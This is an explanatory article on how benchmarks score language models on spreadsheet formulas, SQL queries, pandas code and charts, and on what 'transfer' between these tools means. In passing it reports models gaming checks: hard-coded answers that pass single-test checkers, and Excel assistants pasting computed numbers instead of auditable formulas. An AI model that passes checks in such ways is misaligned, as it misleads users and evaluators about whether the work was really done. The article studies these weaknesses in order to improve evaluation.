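# Testing language models on spreadsheets, SQL and charts, and whether skill in one carries over to the others

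## What the three kinds of software ask of a language model

Much office work with data is done in three kinds of software: spreadsheets, where people keep figures and calculate with them; databases, which hold larger collections of data that many people share; and charting tools, which turn figures into pictures. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do much of this work from a request in ordinary words. Researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Most benchmarks concentrate on one kind of software. Whether a good score with one kind suggests skill with the others depends partly on how much the tools have in common. A table of four rows can show what they share and how they differ.

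| Region | Month | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| North | March | 120 |
| North | April | 80 |
| South | March | 90 |
| South | April | 60 |

Suppose someone wants to know which region sold most in March. The answer is North, with 120 against 90.

### One question, four solutions

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Letters mark the columns and numbers mark the rows, so C2 is the cell where column C meets row 2. A cell holds a number, a piece of text or a formula, which starts with an equals sign and computes a value from other cells. The file as a whole is a workbook, and it may contain many sheets. If the table above fills cells A1 to C5, with its headings in row 1, a user can type North in E2 and South in E3 and put this formula in F2:

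```
=SUMIFS($C$2:$C$5, $A$2:$A$5, E2, $B$2:$B$5, "March")
```

Microsoft's *SUMIFS function* explains that the function adds up the cells in its first range that meet every condition listed after it. Here the region must match the value in E2 and the month must be March. The formula returns 120, and a copy of it in F3 returns 90. The user can compare the two totals directly or use a second formula, `=XLOOKUP(MAX(F2:F3), F2:F3, E2:E3)`, to return the region with the larger one.

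The dollar signs matter because, according to Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel*, a reference without them is relative, so it shifts when the user copies the formula elsewhere. Without them, the copy in F3 would search rows 3 to 6. It would still find South's 90 in row 4, so the answer would be right by luck. If South were listed above North, the copied formula would miss the 120 in row 2 and return 0 for North, and South would wrongly rank first.

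A relational database also stores tables, but of a stricter kind. Every row has the same named columns and each column holds one type of data. The rows have no guaranteed order, as PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, part of the manual of a widely used database system, points out. A query therefore has no counterpart to "cell C2" and must pick out data by column name and value. The list of a database's tables and columns, and of how they link to one another, is its schema. SQL is the usual language for queries, and turning an ordinary question into SQL goes by the name text-to-SQL. If the four rows sit in a table with the name `monthly_sales`, this query returns North:

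```
SELECT region
FROM monthly_sales
WHERE month = 'March'
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY SUM(sales) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The WHERE line keeps the March rows, GROUP BY groups them by region, ORDER BY puts the largest total first, and LIMIT 1 keeps only that one. Real databases usually spread such facts over several tables. The sales table might hold only a code for each region, with the names in a second table. The query then needs a join, which pairs rows from the two tables wherever the codes match. An ordinary join leaves out rows that have no match. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* shows this with weather records. A sale whose region code is missing from the second table would be left out of the total without an error message.

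Many models answer data questions in Python, usually with pandas, the Python library most used for working with tables:

```
import pandas as pd
table = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
march = table[table["month"] == "March"]
totals = march.groupby("region")["sales"].sum()
print(totals.idxmax())
```

These lines do the same things as the SQL query in nearly the same order. pandas' *Comparison with spreadsheets* gives similar equivalents for Excel users, matching a DataFrame (the library's name for a table) to a worksheet and a Series to a column. But when two tables both contain rows with an empty key, pandas joins those rows to each other, which SQL usually does not do. pandas' *Comparison with SQL* warns that this can lead to unexpected results. A model that translated a correct SQL join into pandas piece by piece could therefore get a different number.

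A chart specification is a text that describes a chart, from which a program then draws it. Vega-Lite is one language for such texts. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Vega-Lite* explains its parts as data, a mark (the shape to draw) and encoding channels, which tie columns of the data to visual properties such as horizontal position, height or colour. For the March question:

```
{
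  "data": {"url": "sales.csv"},
  "transform": [{"filter": "datum.month == 'March'"}],
  "mark": "bar",
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "region", "type": "nominal"},
    "y": {"aggregate": "sum", "field": "sales", "type": "quantitative"}
  }
}
```

The result is two bars, one at 120 and one at 90. Vega-Lite adds the axes and grid lines automatically. A person reads the answer, "North", off the taller bar; the specification does not label it as the answer. Spreadsheet programs also offer native charts. Unlike a picture drawn by code, a native chart is an object inside the file that stays linked to its cells and changes when they change.

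### What the tools share

All four solutions require the same reasoning. The model has to understand that "sold most" means the largest total, find the region, month and sales columns, keep the March rows, and add up the sales for each region. Each region in this table has only one March row, so a model that skipped the addition would still answer North.

Other demands are specific to one kind of software. In a spreadsheet, the model must get cell references right and work out from the layout where the data begin, whether a heading is missing and where the answer should go. A database has no such layout, but the model must choose the joins, and a large schema may have several columns that could mean "sales". In a chart, the model must get the numbers right and also display them in a way that doesn't mislead. If the vertical axis started at 80, North's bar would be four times as tall as South's,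 although the true ratio is four to three.

Some evidence supports this division. In *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had models answer the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, in both SQL and pandas. Wrong filter conditions were the most common mistake in both, making up 32.7% of the errors in SQL and 31.7% in Python. Logic errors made up 0.3% of the SQL errors and 17.5% of the Python ones. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that an SQL query describes the result and leaves the steps to the database system, while a Python program has to spell out each step, which gives the model more places to make a mistake. These figures are shares of errors, so they show that models fail in similar ways at filtering, but not that they fail on the same questions.

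### The parts of a benchmark task

A benchmark task has four parts: an instruction for the model, the files or database it has to work with, a reference answer and a checker. The reference answer is the workbook, query result or chart that the benchmark's makers consider correct, and the checker is the program that compares the model's output with it. For the March question, these would be the question itself, the four rows, the word "North" and a line of code that tests whether the output equals "North".

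Real tasks take more care to test. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, uses 912 questions that people asked on Excel forums. One user wanted to extract part of the text from each cell of a column, in a sheet where two columns lacked headings. The task specifies that the results go in cells B3 to B14, which a forum user wouldn't need to say, so that a program can find and check them. The benchmark tests most solutions on more than one workbook, 2,729 in all, which can expose a formula that happens to work on only one set of numbers. This might catch mistakes like the one with the dollar signs above.

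The reference answer can be wrong. One BIRD question asks about schools in Alameda county, but Hu and colleagues found that its reference query selected schools in Lake county. They corrected 259 of the 1,534 reference queries. The method of checking answers also differs by kind of software. Database benchmarks mostly report execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query. Chart benchmarks often use a model judge, a second language model that scores the chart image against a rubric, a list of separate criteria.

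The harder problem is that real requests are vague and have several good answers, while a checker usually accepts one. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of "the average rental price per day" for two films, one at six dollars for two days and one at six dollars for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives 2.00 dollars, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives 1.50. Both readings are fair, but a benchmark that accepts only one marks the other as an error. Xu and colleagues tested four recent models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, on 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings of this sort. Accuracy was 25% against BIRD's own reference answers and 57% when either reading counted. Even the March question can be read in two ways if regions tie. If South had also sold 120, the SQL query above would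 return one region and the bar chart would show two equal bars. BIRD's reference answers return one row in a tie, as do those written for Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, but the questions that Spider took from two earlier datasets usually return every tied row. On questions like these, a score partly measures how well a model matches the conventions behind the reference answers.

### Agents, scaffolds and training

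One way to handle a vague request is to ask the user to clarify it. A model that writes a single reply cannot do this. It takes an agent, which is a language model that works in several steps, using tools and seeing their results. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a database agent that can explore the data, ask the user a question or submit a query at each step. Submitting a query ends the task. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and step limit is called the scaffold.

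Letting a model explore the database and ask questions can raise its score greatly. Li and colleagues selected 171 deliberately vague tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could solve once it had all the missing information, so that failures would mostly reflect the vagueness and not the difficulty of the SQL. The model got 22.8% right when it wrote its query in one go, and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question a simulated user. Even then it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average task, so some of its correct results rested on an assumption that happened to fit. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, and the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard lists the two in separate columns.

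Developers can also train the model further, and two methods are common in this field. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples, such as the March question paired with the SQL query above, and becomes more likely to produce similar queries for similar questions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. For example, it might write eight queries for the March question. A program runs them all, and training makes the model more likely to write queries like those that returned North. The program that assigns the reward is often a benchmark's checker, so any faults in the checker also affect the training. If it accepts only one reading of a vague question, it rewards the model for guessing that reading.

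### Three meanings of transfer

Transfer is the extent to which an ability that a model shows or learns in one kind of software also appears in another. Researchers use the word for three findings that are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

Skill carrying over can mean that a model does the same task equally well in another tool. To test this, researchers keep the model, the question and the data the same and change only the tool, as Hu and colleagues did with SQL and pandas. The scoring has to stay comparable too. Requiring an exact match can mark a Python answer wrong for a harmless difference, such as columns in another order, so Hu and colleagues used a model to judge both the SQL and the pandas results.

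Carrying over can also mean that training in one tool helps in another. Testing this requires measuring the same model on spreadsheets, for example, before and after training it only on SQL. Comparisons between finished models cannot settle the question. TableGPT2, a small model specialised for tables, answered 34.0% of the BIRD questions correctly in SQL and 19.8% in pandas. AutoCoder, a small model specialised for programming, answered 10.2% correctly in SQL and 5.5% in pandas. Hu and colleagues take the low pandas scores as a sign that specialised training may not carry over. But their comparison doesn't include either model before its specialised training, so the pandas scores might have been even lower without it. Both models were also weak in SQL.

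Finally, transfer can mean that scores in one tool predict scores in another. To test this, researchers run many models on two benchmarks and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. The scores may agree only because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, even if practice in SQL doesn't improve spreadsheet formulas. Conversely, if every model had the same helpful SQL training, that training would raise all their spreadsheet scores without explaining any of the differences between them. Agreement between scores is enough for an office choosing a spreadsheet assistant from SQL results, but a developer deciding whether to pay for more SQL training data needs the before-and-after test.

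## Spreadsheet benchmarks scored by comparing cells

A program can mark a spreadsheet task by comparing the cells of the model's workbook with those of a reference workbook. This saves the cost of human markers, but it requires a single right answer for every cell. SpreadsheetBench (2024), a set of 912 forum questions, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It was designed to fix a weakness of earlier tests, which checked each solution on only one workbook.

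### From a forum post to three test cases

Ma and colleagues took their questions from four sites, ExcelForum, Chandoo, MrExcel and ExcelGuru. They kept posts that other users had solved, that included a workbook and that could be tested automatically. They dropped questions about buttons, input boxes and other features specific to one piece of software. Requests were often spread over several replies, so GPT-4 condensed each thread into one instruction, which human annotators checked. The annotators then applied the forum's solution to the workbook to get the reference answer. The workbooks keep many of the irregularities of real ones, with 35.7% holding several tables and 42.7% having tables with nested, incomplete or missing headers.

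Next, the annotators changed the data in most workbooks twice, which gave those questions three test cases each. They looked for awkward cases, such as a cell that should contain a zero but is empty. The model writes one program for each question, and the benchmark runs it on every version of the workbook.

Testing on altered copies of the workbook can expose a hard-coded answer. For the question about March sales, one program might filter the rows, add up the sales and write the winning region into a cell, while another might just write "North". Both produce the same workbook from the original four rows, so a checker with one test case passes both. If South's March sales are 130 in a second copy, the right answer becomes South and the hard-coded "North" fails. The change has to affect the right answer, so "North" would still pass on a copy where only the April figures differ.

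Ma and colleagues calculate two scores. The lenient score is the share of a question's test cases that the program passes, averaged over all questions. The strict score is the share of questions for which the program passes every test case. Suppose a model attempts three questions with three test cases each, and its programs pass three, two and none. Its lenient score is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or 56%, and its strict score is 1/3, or 33%.

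GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, had a lenient score of 18.35% and a strict score of 15.02%. With three test cases per question, this gap means that for between 5% and 10% of the questions, the model wrote a program that worked on some copies of the spreadsheet and failed on others. A benchmark with one test case per question would have counted some of those as solved.

### Scores up to 2025, and the Verified subset

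The other early scores are also out of date. In the 2024 tests, Copilot in Excel, Microsoft's assistant, got a lenient score of 20.0% on a 5% sample of the questions, which the researchers ran by hand. Four Excel experts attempted 50 questions and reached 71.3% on the lenient score and 62.0% on the strict one. By October 2025, the leaderboard reproduced by Shortcut (2025), a company with its own spreadsheet agent, had ChatGPT agent at 45.5% when it worked with Excel files directly and 35.3% otherwise. It had a newer agent mode of Copilot at 57.2% and Shortcut's own product at 59.25%. Google later reported 70.48% for Gemini in Sheets on the full set and described this as close to expert level.

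Some of the remaining failures, perhaps including some of the experts', came from flawed questions. A forum user may not say which date format they want, or may use a function such as TODAY(), whose value changes every day. A cell-by-cell comparison then has no fixed answer to check against. Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) describes the company's clean-up of the benchmark with Ma and colleagues. Reviewers edited 382 of the 912 tasks and removed 216, together almost two thirds of the benchmark. Ma and colleagues then removed 296 more that a simple agent could already solve, which left 400.

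Shortcut ran its agent on these 400 tasks four times. The agent solved 86% of them in an average run and 98.2% at least once. This shows that nearly all the tasks are solvable, but it is weaker evidence for the company's conclusion that they now have unambiguous answers. An agent can solve a vague task by guessing the intended reading in one of four tries, and Shortcut had used the same agent to find the tasks that needed review.

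Agents now score close to the maximum on this subset. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports 370 of 400 tasks correct with Claude Opus 4.7, second only to DealGlass's agent Tetra-Beta-2, at 94.25%. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports 91.25% for an agent from GRID, which makes spreadsheet calculation software. All but three of the 400 tasks passed at least once across GRID's recorded runs, which used several models.

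Single runs stay below 99% largely because of chance. Sigurðarson ran one agent five times on the same 100 tasks, with the model set to pick its most likely output at every step, and 12 tasks still switched between pass and fail. GPT for Work disputes 19 of its 30 failures, and found that 7 of the 11 it accepts as real errors were solved correctly in at least half of the reruns. The top three scores are 3 points apart, or 12 tasks. The subset can still distinguish a weak agent from a good one, but it can hardly rank the good ones.

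### Whole business workbooks

Several of the original researchers and three companies, including Shortcut, produced a harder successor, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026). It has 321 tasks, which 20 finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours building from company filings and other public financial data. They first made a complete, consistent workbook, then removed part of it, added errors or asked for a chart. The average task has 11.8 sheets and requires changes to 593.5 cells. Instructions average 429 words, compared with 86 in the original benchmark.

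In the 100 financial modelling tasks, the model fills gaps in a set of linked forecasts. In one task, it must calculate five years of tax at a rate given on another sheet, with no tax in years without a profit, and then several other figures. The 97 template tasks are similar but smaller, mostly on a single sheet. In the 100 debugging tasks, the instruction doesn't include the location or type of the errors. For example, a total may count the same debt twice, or a formula may mix figures in thousands with figures in millions. The last 24 tasks require charts, which a model judge scores.

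Each task must have only one correct solution, so the workbook and the instruction alone must determine what belongs in every cell. To check this, two experts who had not built the task solved it without seeing the reference workbook, and the team compared the results. The team dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidate tasks and repaired 96 of those it kept.

The rule makes comparing cells much fairer, but it also excludes the many real requests that have several good answers. It is also hard to apply to debugging. One instruction is to "audit and fix this file thoroughly", and it includes "best practice violations" among the possible errors. A careful accountant could well improve a cell that is unchanged in the reference workbook.

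*SpreadsheetBench 2* uses two scores for everything except charts. The first is the share of a task's target cells whose values match the reference workbook, averaged over all tasks. Target cells are those that differ between the input workbook and the reference. The second score is the share of tasks in which every cell of the workbook matches, including cells the model should have left alone. A single stray edit outside the target cells therefore fails a task on the second score without affecting the first.

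Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models in the paper:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Average cells to change | Target cells right | Workbooks right in every cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% |

These percentages correspond to 51, 34 and 12 workbooks. Adding 15 points for charts gives 112 out of 321, the overall score of 34.89%. Without the charts, the score would be 97 out of 297, or 32.7%.

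The two scores can rank models differently. On the template tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got more target cells right than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (86.06% against 83.84%) but completed fewer workbooks without a mistake (28.87% against 35.05%). Someone who wants to use the workbook as it is would prefer GPT-5.2's result, though someone who will check every cell anyway might prefer Gemini's.

### Why the errors must cluster

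A model can get 90% of the cells right and finish a third of the workbooks perfectly. Whether that third seems surprisingly high or low depends on whether the errors are independent of one another.

If errors in different cells are independent, the chance that a whole workbook is right is the chance of getting one cell right, raised to the power of the number of cells. At 99% per cell, the chance of getting 100 cells right is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 89.69% per cell and 1,164 cells, it is about 1 in 10^55, so Claude Opus 4.6 should not have completed a single modelling workbook of average size. Variation in workbook size can't explain the result, because independent errors at this rate would give a 34% chance of perfection only in a workbook with about ten cells to change. Even for the template tasks, with about 66 cells each, only 0.4% of the workbooks would be perfect if errors were independent,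 but the model got 52.58% of them perfect.

So the errors cluster, partly in certain workbooks. Of the 100 modelling workbooks, 34 have every target cell right, and the other 66 contain all the mistakes. For the average over all 100 to be 89.69%, those 66 must average (89.69 − 34) / 66, or 84.4%. In a workbook of average size, that would leave about 180 wrong cells.

The rest of the clustering is within workbooks, where one mistake can make many cells wrong. People usually write a formula once and copy it along a row, and other formulas then use the results. *SpreadsheetBench 2* includes a financial model of Procter & Gamble in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to calculate the ratio of debt to equity for every period. Claude followed the formula next to it, which used both long-term and short-term debt, but the reference workbook counts only long-term debt. In one cell, the ratio came out at 0.4591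 instead of 0.2265. Claude got 88.24% of the workbook's target cells right.

In a debugging task on a 13-sheet model of a company takeover, Claude Opus 4.6 found all three places where the workbook counted something twice. It fixed two but left the third because it wasn't sure this was an error. The remaining double count affected other cells, and 89.74% of the workbook's target cells were correct.

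The share of correct cells is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes a model made. A wrong growth rate at the top of a five-year monthly forecast can spoil 60 cells, while a wrong figure in a final summary spoils one. It may be more useful to treat a workbook as a series of separate decisions. If a workbook required ten independent decisions and the model got each one right 90% of the time, it would get all ten right 35% of the time, close to the 34% it achieved. The figure of ten is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the decisions in these tasks, and differences in difficulty between workbooks would produce a similar pattern. It does suggest that work on improving models should focus on reducing wrong decisions rather than on raising accuracy on single cells.

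The researchers' analysis of failed attempts also supports this. The most common causes were that the model had not looked at enough of the workbook before editing it, and that it made the right kind of change in the wrong cells. In one banking workbook, the model wrote textbook formulas that referred to rows holding other things, and it got 3 of 73 cells right.

### Scaffolds, products and newer models

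All eight models worked in the same scaffold, which allowed up to 50 steps and had tools for running commands (including Python programs), displaying the workbook with its formulas and values, and submitting the result. To see how much the scaffold mattered, the researchers ran one model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, in four scaffolds on 50 tasks. In their own scaffold, GLM-5 got 46.32% of target cells right and had an overall task score of 15.45%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, it got 43.47% of cells right and had a task score of 14.20%. With two other coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, the share of correct cells stayed within about 4 points of the best, but the task score fell to 8.66%.

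*SpreadsheetBench 2* takes this as a sign that general coding scaffolds produce plausible edits but fail on whole workbooks. However, with 50 tasks, the gap between 15.45% and 8.66% is only three or four tasks, and GRID's reruns show that the results on that many tasks can easily change by chance.

Still, scaffolds probably matter, because many agents edit workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that can write a formula but can't calculate it. Sigurðarson describes a task in which the formula in cell B323 searched a range that included B323, so its value depended on itself. An agent that can recalculate the workbook can confirm that its fix works. But GRID sells software that recalculates workbooks, and Sigurðarson gives no results for the same agent without it.

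The researchers also had people operate four finished products (Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel, Kimi Sheet and GLM in Excel) by hand on 30 difficult tasks. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%, but none of the products beat the leading models in the benchmark's own scaffold. The 30 tasks were harder than the full set, so the 15.4% is not comparable with the 34.89%.

The benchmark's leaderboard lists only runs from March 2026. Kimi (2026) published scores for newer models in July, when it released Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 34.8%, Claude Fable 5 34.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 32.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 31.6%. The first two are effectively tied, because the gap between them is smaller than the 0.3 points one task is worth. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, gives results for other kinds of office work but no SpreadsheetBench score.

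The best score did not change between March and July, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6. However, Kimi ran the models in Claude Code or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rather than in the benchmark's scaffold. A weaker scaffold could have hidden real progress, or newer models may be no better at these tasks. Only running the old and new models in the same scaffold would show which.

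### Finance tasks without fixed cells

Comparing cells doesn't work when the language model has to design the workbook, because two good analysts would lay it out differently. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) collects such tasks from two financial modelling competitions and a training course. In one, the agent receives a description of a fund that is considering buying a fictional company. It has to build linked forecasts of profit, assets, debts and cash, then calculate the yearly return over ten years. The median reference workbook has 2,600 cells, compared with about 100 in SpreadsheetBench.

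Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges each workbook against a reference solution and a rubric, which covers accuracy, formula quality and format. It marks each criterion as a pass or a fail. The researchers combine these marks into a weighted score out of 100, and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective. When they tested the judge against 408 decisions by finance experts, it agreed with 92% of them. The disagreements matter more for the score of a single workbook than for an average over many.

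In return, the judge can catch faults that comparing values would miss. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them in as plain numbers. The numbers were correct, but the judge failed the workbook because a colleague could not have checked the calculation or changed an assumption. Yen and colleagues found that Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro often pasted in numbers too. SpreadsheetBench's altered copies were meant to catch hard-coded answers, but they only work when the model submits a program that can be rerun on new data, not a finished workbook. *SpreadsheetBench 2* compares calculated values with one reference workbook, so it can also mark a pasted number as correct.

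The best score was 92.4 on easy tasks, which need little financial knowledge, and 72.6 on tasks that a recent graduate could not do without help. These are points on a rubric, so a workbook can score 72.6 and still contain an error that makes it useless.

Yen and colleagues also found that the same model did much better in its maker's scaffold than in theirs, while *SpreadsheetBench 2* found no advantage for finished products. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the products in *SpreadsheetBench 2* were mostly Excel add-ins. On MBABench, Claude Code and Claude's desktop and web versions did well, but the experts who inspected the workbooks thought the Excel add-ins were worse than the web version.

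Finch, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), resembles messy office work more closely. Its 172 workflows draw on the emails and spreadsheets of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and of other financial institutions. A single workflow can combine data entry, calculation, a search through other files and a written report. Human experts marked the finished work, and the researchers also built an automatic model judge. GPT-5.1 Pro, the best system tested, passed 38.4% of the workflows. This figure can't be compared directly with the 34.89% on *SpreadsheetBench 2*, because a pass on Finch depends on a judgement of the whole piece of work.

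### Formula tasks made from SQL

Some spreadsheet tasks began as database tasks. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *NL2Formula*, took questions from existing text-to-SQL datasets and converted the SQL answers into spreadsheet formulas. With the sales table from earlier, a question about which regions sold more than 100 in March might have this reference query:

```
SELECT region FROM monthly_sales
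WHERE month = 'March' AND sales > 100;
```

The corresponding formula would be:

```
=FILTER(A2:A5, (B2:B5="March")*(C2:C5>100))
```

The query and the formula both return North. Conversion is an easy way to produce tens of thousands of formula tasks, and it gives researchers pairs of tasks that differ mainly in the language of the answer. But the tables also come from the database datasets and lack the irregular layouts of the forum workbooks. If models do well on both text-to-SQL and NL2Formula, that is partly because the questions are the same, and it is weak evidence of how they would handle an ordinary office workbook.

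## Database benchmarks scored by running the query

Checking a database query is much like checking a spreadsheet. The checker runs the model's query and a reference query on the task's database and compares the results. But a spreadsheet task can name the cells where the answers belong, such as B3 to B14, while a query returns a new table whose columns depend on the query and whose rows may come in any order. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide which differences between two tables count as mistakes.

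Comparing the text of queries instead of running them can reject correct answers, because many different queries can be right. To find the latest date in a column, one query may sort the dates and keep the top one, while another takes the maximum. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, studied 21 systems submitted to the Spider benchmark. Even a lenient comparison, which matched queries clause by clause, had a false rejection rate of 2.6% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

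### Execution accuracy

Most database benchmarks therefore report execution accuracy. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, define it for their benchmark, BIRD, in this way:

```
EX = (1/N) × Σ 1(V̂ₙ = Vₙ),  summed over n = 1 to N
```

N is the number of questions, Vₙ is the result of the reference query for question n, and V̂ₙ is the result of the model's query. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the two results are the same and 0 if they differ.

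The formula doesn't define "the same". BIRD compares the two results as sets, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) notes, so it ignores row order and repeated rows. This is fair for most questions. But suppose a question asks for regions by March sales, highest first, and the correct answer is North, then South. A query that returns South, then North still passes, and so does one that lists each region twice. Comparing the rows in order would catch the wrong sorting, but it would also reject good answers to questions that don't ask for any order.

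### A wrong query that passes and a useful one that fails

The four-row sales table from earlier is enough to show two larger problems. The question is again which region sold most in March, and the reference query returns "North". Suppose a model forgets the filter for March:

```
SELECT region
FROM monthly_sales
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY SUM(sales) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This query adds up both months, which gives 200 for North and 150 for South. It returns "North" and passes, although it answers a different question.

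Another model remembers the filter and also returns the total:

```
SELECT region, SUM(sales)
FROM monthly_sales
WHERE month = 'March'
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY SUM(sales) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query returns one row with two values, "North" and 120. It fails the test because the expected row has only one value, though most people would be happy with this answer.

A second database reveals the missing filter. If South's April sales are 200 instead of 60, its total for both months is 290, but its March sales are still 90.

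| Database | Reference query | Query without the March filter | Query that adds the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | North | North | North, 120 |
| South's April sales raised to 200 | North | South | North, 120 |

This is the same idea as SpreadsheetBench's altered workbooks. It does nothing for the query with the extra column, which fails on every database.

Zhong and colleagues turned the idea into a general method. No program can determine, for all pairs of queries, whether the two give the same result on every possible database, so they look for a small collection of databases that is likely to expose mistakes. For each reference query, they generate variants with one change each, such as a different number, a different comparison sign or a missing condition. A query without the March filter is one such variant. They then fill up to 1,000 databases with random data and keep a database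 only if it exposes a variant that the ones already kept have missed. For Spider's 1,034 development questions, they kept an average of 42 databases per question.

Checking on a single database gave scores 6.5 points higher on average than this stricter test, and 11 points higher on the hardest questions. The ranking of the 21 systems hardly changed over all questions (a rank correlation of 0.98), but changed more on the hardest ones (0.82). So a single database may be good enough for choosing between systems and still exaggerate how often they are right.

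The method is slower, taking 75 minutes instead of 1.2 to run all the reference queries. Random data can also break rules that real data follows. In a basketball database, the team with the higher score wins, but random data may list the team with the lower score as the winner. A query that compares the scores would then fail, although it works on any real results. Extra columns are another problem. Someone who asks for the oldest person might welcome the age next to the name, so Zhong and colleagues suggest writing several reference queries for such questions.

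### Spider and BIRD

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built *Spider* to stop models from succeeding by memorisation. In many earlier datasets, the same query appeared in both training and test, with only the wording of the question changed. For *Spider*, 11 students wrote 10,181 questions and 5,693 queries for 200 databases, most with several linked tables, and models were tested on databases that were not in the training data. TypeSQL, a model of the time, got 33.0% of the queries right when it had trained on other questions about the same databases, but 8.2% when the databases were new. The best model on new databases got 12.4%.

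To keep the task manageable, the students avoided vague questions and questions that needed outside knowledge. They would not ask for the most popular class at a university, for example, because "popular" could refer to ratings or enrolment. They also replaced abbreviated column names with ordinary words.

Spider's first checker compared queries clause by clause instead of running them. It ignored the values in the conditions, so a query that filtered for April would have matched one that filtered for March. Yu and colleagues planned to add execution accuracy, but warned that a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. By 2024, systems based on GPT-4 had an execution accuracy of 91.2% on Spider. Spider's questions were also adapted for other tests, including the chart benchmark nvBench.

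BIRD uses larger and messier databases than Spider. It has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, with an average of 549,000 rows each, compared with 2,000 in Spider. Some columns store salaries as text, with a currency sign and commas that the query must remove before calculating an average. Others use codes that outsiders can't interpret. Many questions therefore come with a written hint, for example that only accounts of the type "OWNER" are eligible for loans.

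BIRD's hints raise scores by about 20 percentage points. GPT-4 answered 54.89% of the test questions correctly with the hints and 34.88% without them. The human comparison group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96% with the hints and 72.37% without them. An analyst in a new job would have to find out such facts without help, so BIRD's usual score, which includes the hints, doesn't test a good part of the work.

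Two people separately wrote a reference query for each BIRD question. If their queries returned the same result, they were accepted, and otherwise experts resolved the disagreement. Li, Hui and colleagues argue that two skilled people are unlikely to make mistakes that lead to the same wrong result in a large database. For the same reason, a model's wrong query is unlikely to return the right result by luck, but only if the result contains a lot of information. A wrong query rarely returns the right list of 300 customers, but it can easily return the right region if there are only two. BIRD checks each query on one database, so it can't detect these lucky matches.

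BIRD's makers have relaxed the comparison in one respect. Their website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, announced in July 2023 that when several rows tie for first place, a query is valid if it returns either one of them or all of them.

### Company warehouses in Spider 2.0

The databases in BIRD are still small by company standards. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 632 tasks built from public datasets in cloud data warehouses, online tutorials and real data projects. Data warehouses are large databases that companies use for analysis, and different warehouse systems have their own dialects of SQL. Some columns contain further tables. In some tasks, the agent also had to read and change a project's program files. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the tasks.

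*FlexSQL* (Pham, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that shows why database size matters. The question asks for patents in materials science from early 2014 and the number of earlier patents each one cites. The database has 48 tables, and no table or column name mentions materials science. The agent has to discover that one column of one table identifies the field by nine codes, MS-01 to MS-09. One system missed that table and returned all patents from the period. Another found it but counted citations from three different tables, and its totals were about ten times too high.

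That question can also reasonably be read in several ways, because "earlier patents" might or might not include foreign patents and pending applications. FlexSQL handles this by writing several plans based on different readings and voting on the results. With eight attempts per question, a mid-sized open model produced at least one correct result for 78.68% of the questions, but the vote picked a correct one for only 59.74%. For about one question in five, then, the model produced a correct result that the vote failed to select.

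Spider 2.0 also changed the checker. Questions often don't say which columns to return, so the checking scripts look only at the essential ones. "North, 120" would now pass. So would "North, 95" if the script checks only the region, even though the figure is wrong. Lei and colleagues accepted this risk in order to reject fewer good answers.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports leaderboard scores as of 24 September 2026, and the table combines these with earlier figures from the benchmarks' makers.

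| Benchmark | Columns per database | Words per reference query | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 27.1 | 18.5 | 12.4% (exact matching) | 91.2% (2024) |
| BIRD | 54.2 | 30.9 | 54.9% (GPT-4) | 82.4% (September 2026) |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 812.1 | 161.8 | 23.8% | 96.7% (September 2026) |

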